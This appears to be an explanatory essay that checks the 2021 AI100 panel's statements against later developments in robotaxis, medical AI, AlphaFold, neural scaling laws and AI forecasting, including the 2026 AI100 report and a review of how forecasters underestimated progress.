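Besides the driverless services in Phoenix and outside Beijing, the panel noted the spread of driver assistance in ordinary cars. AI100's *SQ9. What are the most promising opportunities for AI?* contrasted this spread with the slow arrival of self-driving cars and suggested that drivers may value sharing control.

Waymo, the Alphabet company behind the Phoenix service, opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that this brought its total to 14 cities. Denver's snowy winters are very different from the easy weather the panel had noted in Phoenix.

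Waymo does not publish the size of its fleet in each city. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cited Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. The ten largest fleets total at least 3,600 cars, but several are small, and Denver's has only dozens. Waymo reported 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before, and over 400,000 a week in early 2026. In China, Baidu's service provided 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025.

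The panel blamed the delay on the need for "exceptional levels of safety", and the experience of Cruise, Waymo's main American rival, supports that explanation. In October 2023 a Cruise car struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just knocked into its path, then dragged her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's permits, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. Waymo has a better record. In a study of 56.7 million driverless miles, its researchers found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than they would expect from human drivers on the same roads. Waymo has an interest in that result, though, and serious crashes are so rare that the estimate has a wide margin of error. Its cars have also made mistakes that few people would, and in December 2025 it recalled their software because some had driven past stopped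 school buses.

Waymo was still raising money in February 2026, when investors put in $16 billion. Full autonomy came late and cost a great deal, as the panel implied, so statement 8 is *borne out*. Robotaxis have spread beyond a few easy places, but the panel did not say they would stay there through the 2020s.

### Medicine

The first part of Statement 9, that hospitals and doctors would use more AI, is easy to confirm. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who used some form of AI in their work rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had listed more than 1,200 authorised medical devices that use AI, most of them for reading scans.

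Some of these uses now have strong evidence. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which AI selected which scans needed a second reader and marked suspicious areas. Screening with AI found 29% more cancers and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists. In results published in January 2026, the AI group also had slightly fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, which suggests that the extra cancers found at screening were not all harmless.

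Software that takes notes for doctors, another use on the panel's list, has spread quickly but has brought smaller benefits. In a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, one product cut the time doctors spent on each note by about 10% compared with the control group, while a second made no clear difference.

In the other part of statement 9, the panel said that risk scores "appear exceptionally promising". Researchers often judge such a score by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates above one who does not. This probability is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital records software, sold a score for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In June 2021, three months before the panel's report, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published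 an independent test of that score. Epic had reported probabilities of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. The score missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

The panel's own example was a different Epic product, the Deterioration Index. A 2024 study compared it with five other scores on more than 360,000 admissions to seven Yale hospitals. The Deterioration Index got 0.81, while a British checklist that nurses can add up by hand from measurements such as pulse and breathing rate got 0.83. A machine-learning system called eCART did best, with 0.90, though some of the researchers had a financial stake in it. Machine learning can clearly help here, but a widely sold AI product that hospitals could buy in 2021 did worse than a free checklist.

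Predicting which patients are at risk helps only if staff act on the prediction, and some of the best results come from hospitals that planned for this. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, which the panel cited for its work on predicting transfers to intensive care, built a warning system that pages doctors when a patient's risk is high and tells them how soon to respond. After it went into use, deaths on the general medical ward among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the hospital may explain part of the drop. At Stanford, alerts from the Deterioration Index, a score of only middling accuracy, prompted a doctor and a nurse to discuss the patient. Researchers compared patients just above and just below the alert threshold, who were otherwise much alike. Those above it were about 10 percentage points less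 likely to need emergency care or a transfer to intensive care, or to die.

Statement 9 is *partly borne out*. The use of AI in medicine grew as the panel expected, but "exceptionally promising" was too generous a description of the risk scores that hospitals were buying.

### The missing protein

The answer's passage on health mentions "drug discovery, and basic life science research" but not AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its chemical building blocks. The shape largely determines what a protein does, and finding it in the laboratory can take months or years. In November 2020, while the panel was at work, AlphaFold 2's predictions in an international contest were often about as accurate as laboratory measurements.

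The panel mentioned AlphaFold briefly in two answers, but not in the one on the most important advances. In its answer on grand challenges, it counted AlphaFold's 2020 success among the "needed breakthroughs" that inspire researchers. In its answer on opportunities, it said that the system had made significant progress and that much more automation in chemistry and biology would follow. Three months after the report came out, *Science* named AlphaFold 2 its breakthrough of the year, as AIhub's *Artificial intelligence in 2021* (2021) recorded. In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold 2.

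## Scaling, and what could have been foreseen in 2021

The 2021 panel knew that language models were growing and that the growth had helped. In its answer to Standing Question 2, it credited "ever-increasing data resources and computing power" with supporting the advances in language. In that account, scale helped researchers get more out of better designs. The answer doesn't suggest that a developer could spend a hundred times as much on training an existing design and expect a much better model. OpenAI had published measurements supporting that expectation 20 months earlier.

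### What the panel wrote about general AI

AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* came closer to the idea. It explained the transformer and called transformers trained on unlabelled data "a promising tool for creating more general AI systems". It also noted that such a model can take on a difficult new task immediately or after a little fine-tuning. This partly makes up for the omission of GPT-3's main result from the answer on advances.

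But transformers were one item on a long list. The panel gave as much attention to meta-learning, which trains a network to learn later tasks faster, and to rewarding systems for exploring. It described all these approaches as "only early steps" and wanted further research to show that they could scale to the variety of the real world. It considered common sense the missing ingredient, and thought AI systems would "perhaps" never gain it without closer ties to the physical world. In the summary at the front of AI100's full report, the panel wrote more firmly that without such ties AI systems "will likely remain very far from human abilities".

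Standing Question 12, on whether "building in how we think" works in the long run, dealt more directly with scale. The phrase echoes Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that researchers keep trying to build human knowledge into their systems, and that general methods which exploit growing computing power keep overtaking those systems. The panel was less sure. It pointed out that deep learning needs data that may not exist. For example, a hospital might want to make predictions about heart-lung transplants, but surgeons have performed only a few hundred. It added that changing a single pixel could make a program mistake a bus for a banana. Both points were fair, but neither bears much on what happens when a network trained on a large part of the web gets bigger.

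### The scaling law

In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers of many sizes on different amounts of text and recorded each one's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts. If a model gives probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. The researchers averaged this over many tokens. When they divided the computing power sensibly between a bigger model and more training, the loss followed a simple formula:

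L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is the computing power spent on training and C₀ is a constant fitted to the results. Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A loss of 3 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 5%. Starting from there, ten times the computing power lowers the loss to 2.67 and raises the probability to about 7%, and a hundred times lowers the loss to 2.38 and raises the probability to about 9%. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or roughly a million, times the computing power.

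Although these returns look poor, the law mattered because it was regular. It held across training runs whose computing power differed by a factor of more than a million, and details such as the number of layers made little difference. A company could therefore estimate how well its next model would predict text before paying to train it. When OpenAI trained GPT-3, the trend continued for roughly another hundredfold increase in computing power, with only small deviations. In October 2020, around the time the panel started work, OpenAI researchers reported similar laws for images, video and mathematics problems.

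A sceptic could still point out that Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten eventually. They guessed, with a wide margin of error, that this might happen at around a trillion parameters, and GPT-3 already had about a sixth of that number.

The larger difficulty for forecasters was that loss is an average over all kinds of text, and very few tokens depend on any particular skill. Given worked examples in the prompt, the version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters got only about half of two-digit additions right, while the full version with 175 billion got essentially all of them right, a jump that forecasters could not have predicted from the loss curve.

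Part of the reason is that many tests give no credit for a nearly correct answer. Suppose a problem takes five steps and one mistake spoils the result. If a model's chance of getting each step right rises from 60% to 90%, its chance of solving the problem rises from 8% to 59%. Steady improvement on the individual steps can therefore look like a sudden new ability. In 2021 a reader of the scaling papers could estimate the loss of a much larger successor to GPT-3 reasonably well, but could not predict whether it would write reliable programs or pass a law exam.

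Kaplan and colleagues' advice on scaling also turned out to be wrong. They had recommended putting most of any extra computing power into larger models, so a developer with ten times as much would make the model about 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much training text. In March 2022, after training more than 400 models, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that model size and training text should grow at the same rate, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in computing power.

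They tested the new recipe with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier Gopher used about the same computing power, but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. It was trained on 20 tokens per parameter and GPT-3 on fewer than two, so by this standard GPT-3 was far too large for its training data. The best published evidence in 2021 therefore contained a substantial error, and correcting it sped up progress.

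### Three forecasts from August 2021

Three publications from the month before the panel's report give an idea of what other informed people expected.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, by Bommasani, Hudson and more than 100 colleagues, came from Stanford itself. They coined the term "foundation model" for a model, such as BERT or GPT-3, that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. They argued that scale had produced abilities nobody designed, and that many applications would soon share the strengths and flaws of a few underlying models. They also wrote of the "impending widespread deployment" of these models. They gave no dates or test scores, so their work is hardly easier to grade than the panel's, but they treated scale as central.

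The panel very likely had access to this view. Percy Liang, who led the foundation-model project, was on the standing committee named in AI100's report, as were two of his co-authors, Russ Altman and Erik Brynjolfsson. The panel wrote the text, but the committee commented on its drafts in detail.

Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at a small institute concerned with long-term risks from AI, was much more specific. *What 2026 Looks Like* describes the coming years one at a time, based on what seemed to him most plausible at each step. In his scenario, companies in 2022 fine-tune huge transformers to answer questions and hold conversations, and people find the chatbots entertaining but erratic. In 2023 the models are bigger, training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and excitement is growing. This is a fairly good description of what happened, though some advances came sooner than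 he expected. He expected a program to match experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but in November 2022 Meta announced one that ranked among the top 10% of players in an online league.

Kokotajlo's success is weaker evidence than it looks. Many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and readers remember his essay because it turned out well. It shows that someone could predict chatbots from the published research, without inside knowledge of ChatGPT, but not that a panel of 17 should have known to trust him over everyone else.

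Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offered a better test of what careful forecasters expected, because he fixed the questions in advance and paid for accuracy. One question was about performance on MATH, a collection of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time solved about 7% of them, and the forecasters' central prediction for the end of June 2022 was 12.7%. Google's Minerva had reached 50.3% by then. The forecasters had expected about that score in 2025, and even that had seemed surprisingly fast to Steinhardt.

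They also underestimated progress on a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, predicting a score of 57% when Chinchilla scored 67.5%. But they overestimated progress in making image recognition withstand deliberately altered pictures. The panel's bus and banana examples illustrated this weakness, and the panel was right to be cautious about it.

Reading the scaling law more closely would not have made the forecasts accurate. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", which Steinhardt co-wrote, estimated in March 2021 that a model would need around 10^35 parameters to reach 40% if scores kept rising with size at the same rate. Minerva passed that score with 540 billion (5.4 × 10^11), more than 20 orders of magnitude fewer. It did so well because Google had also trained it on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, got it to write out its reasoning, and took the most common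 answer from many attempts. Scale made these methods work much better.

The panel misjudged both the speed and the direction of progress. Its mistake about speed is easier to excuse, because almost everyone underestimated that, including people with money at stake. The direction was easier to foresee. In September 2021 the panel could have written that language models would probably keep improving as developers trained them with more data and computing power, and that companies would soon offer them to the public for a wide range of tasks. The scaling law and the GPT-3 paper had both appeared before the panel first met, although the August publications came too late to help much with a report due in September.

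### Was the panel asked to forecast?

The panel's best defence is that Standing Question 2 was about the most important advances in AI to date, and the panel listed them. It should not be faulted because more interesting advances came later.

The panel's assignment also drew its attention away from scaling. According to the preface to AI100's report, the standing committee defined the assignment in summer 2019, before the scaling law or GPT-3 was published, under the title "Permeating Influences of AI in Everyday Life". The committee was particularly interested in systems that already affected people through loans, criminal sentencing and care. A panel recruited for that task had good reason to focus on biased risk scores instead of the training budgets of a few laboratories.

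This defence works well for the answer on advances but less well for the report as a whole, because Standing Question 5 asked about the *prospects* for more general AI, and the panel's answer included a prediction ("will likely"). AIhub's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)* (2021) reported that the programme's mission was to "better track and anticipate" the spread of AI through society. The panel also annotated the 2016 report in an appendix, so it knew that a later panel would probably do the same to its own.

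### The 2026 panel's answer

The third report treats scaling as the main explanation for recent advances, whereas the 2021 panel had treated it as a supporting factor. In the list of takeaways that Smith reproduced, the 2026 panel wrote that scaling "has powered the chief advances in generative AI over the last five years".

The new panel added that this source of progress is running into limits. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, described two: developers are running short of new, high-quality data, and the computing power for the most advanced models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

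The data limit follows partly from the Chinchilla recipe. For a hundredfold increase in computing power, the 2020 advice was to use only about 3.5 times as much text. The 2022 Chinchilla advice is to use ten times as much, and the supply of good human writing grows far more slowly than that.

Still, there is reason to be cautious about the claim that scaling is reaching its limits. Reasoning models improve their answers by using more computing power after training as well as during it, so a shift towards them is partly a shift in where developers spend money. The 2021 panel also suspected that the dominant approach was nearing its end. Its 2026 successor has much more evidence, including real shortages, but is making a similar kind of prediction.

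The 2026 panel wrote that few people, even five years earlier, had predicted where AI would be, and that the next five years should be just as surprising if the pace continues. Constantin quoted its warning that "This report will be out of date by the time you read it." Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, sat on both the 2021 and 2026 panels.

According to Stanford HAI's announcement, *AI100* (2026), Wooldridge would use his talk on 18 November 2026 to ask why the field's insiders had "underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go".

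In hpd's interview *KI ist zu einer prägenden Kraft unserer Welt geworden* (2026), Iyad Rahwan, another member of the 2026 panel, said the 2021 report had been very positive about the potential for rapid progress but had failed to foresee the "ChatGPT moment". He attributed that failure partly to the surprising power of scaling laws. Researchers were used to waiting for new ideas, he said, and had not expected enlarging existing models to achieve so much by itself.

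This is probably right about the habit of mind, and it fits the panel's long list of approaches to general AI, most of which were new ideas that needed more research. But Rahwan went too far in saying that progress had needed no conceptual breakthroughs. OpenAI's contractors preferred a small model trained on human feedback to a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size, and reasoning models needed a new way of using reinforcement learning. Someone who expected progress from scale alone in 2021 would have expected models to get better at predicting text, but might not have foreseen the chatbot.

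### How other forecasters did

Forecasters have kept making the same mistake, even with much more evidence. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions made mostly in 2025 with what had happened by October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI researchers did better but still expected progress to be too slow. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18.

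Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, included his own forecasting errors. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, a score he had expected around 2030.

The largest miss concerned new mathematics, which the 2021 panel had listed as an open challenge. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a $1 million reward each, in about 2054. Todd wrote that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and in November it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, also one of the seven. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. That forecast gets a squared-error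 score of 0.86, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

Todd's explanation of his mistakes resembles the difficulty with the scaling law. He had not appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%. The faster progress since 2024 continued, but in early 2025 he was also unsure whether it would, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

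His comparison covers only about 18 months and a limited set of questions, some of which Todd picked himself, so it cannot show how the 2021 panel would have done if asked for numerical forecasts. It does make the panel's caution look less unusual. The cautious forecasters were also right about some things. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Constantin reported that the 2026 panel could not find AI's economic impact in the macroeconomic data.
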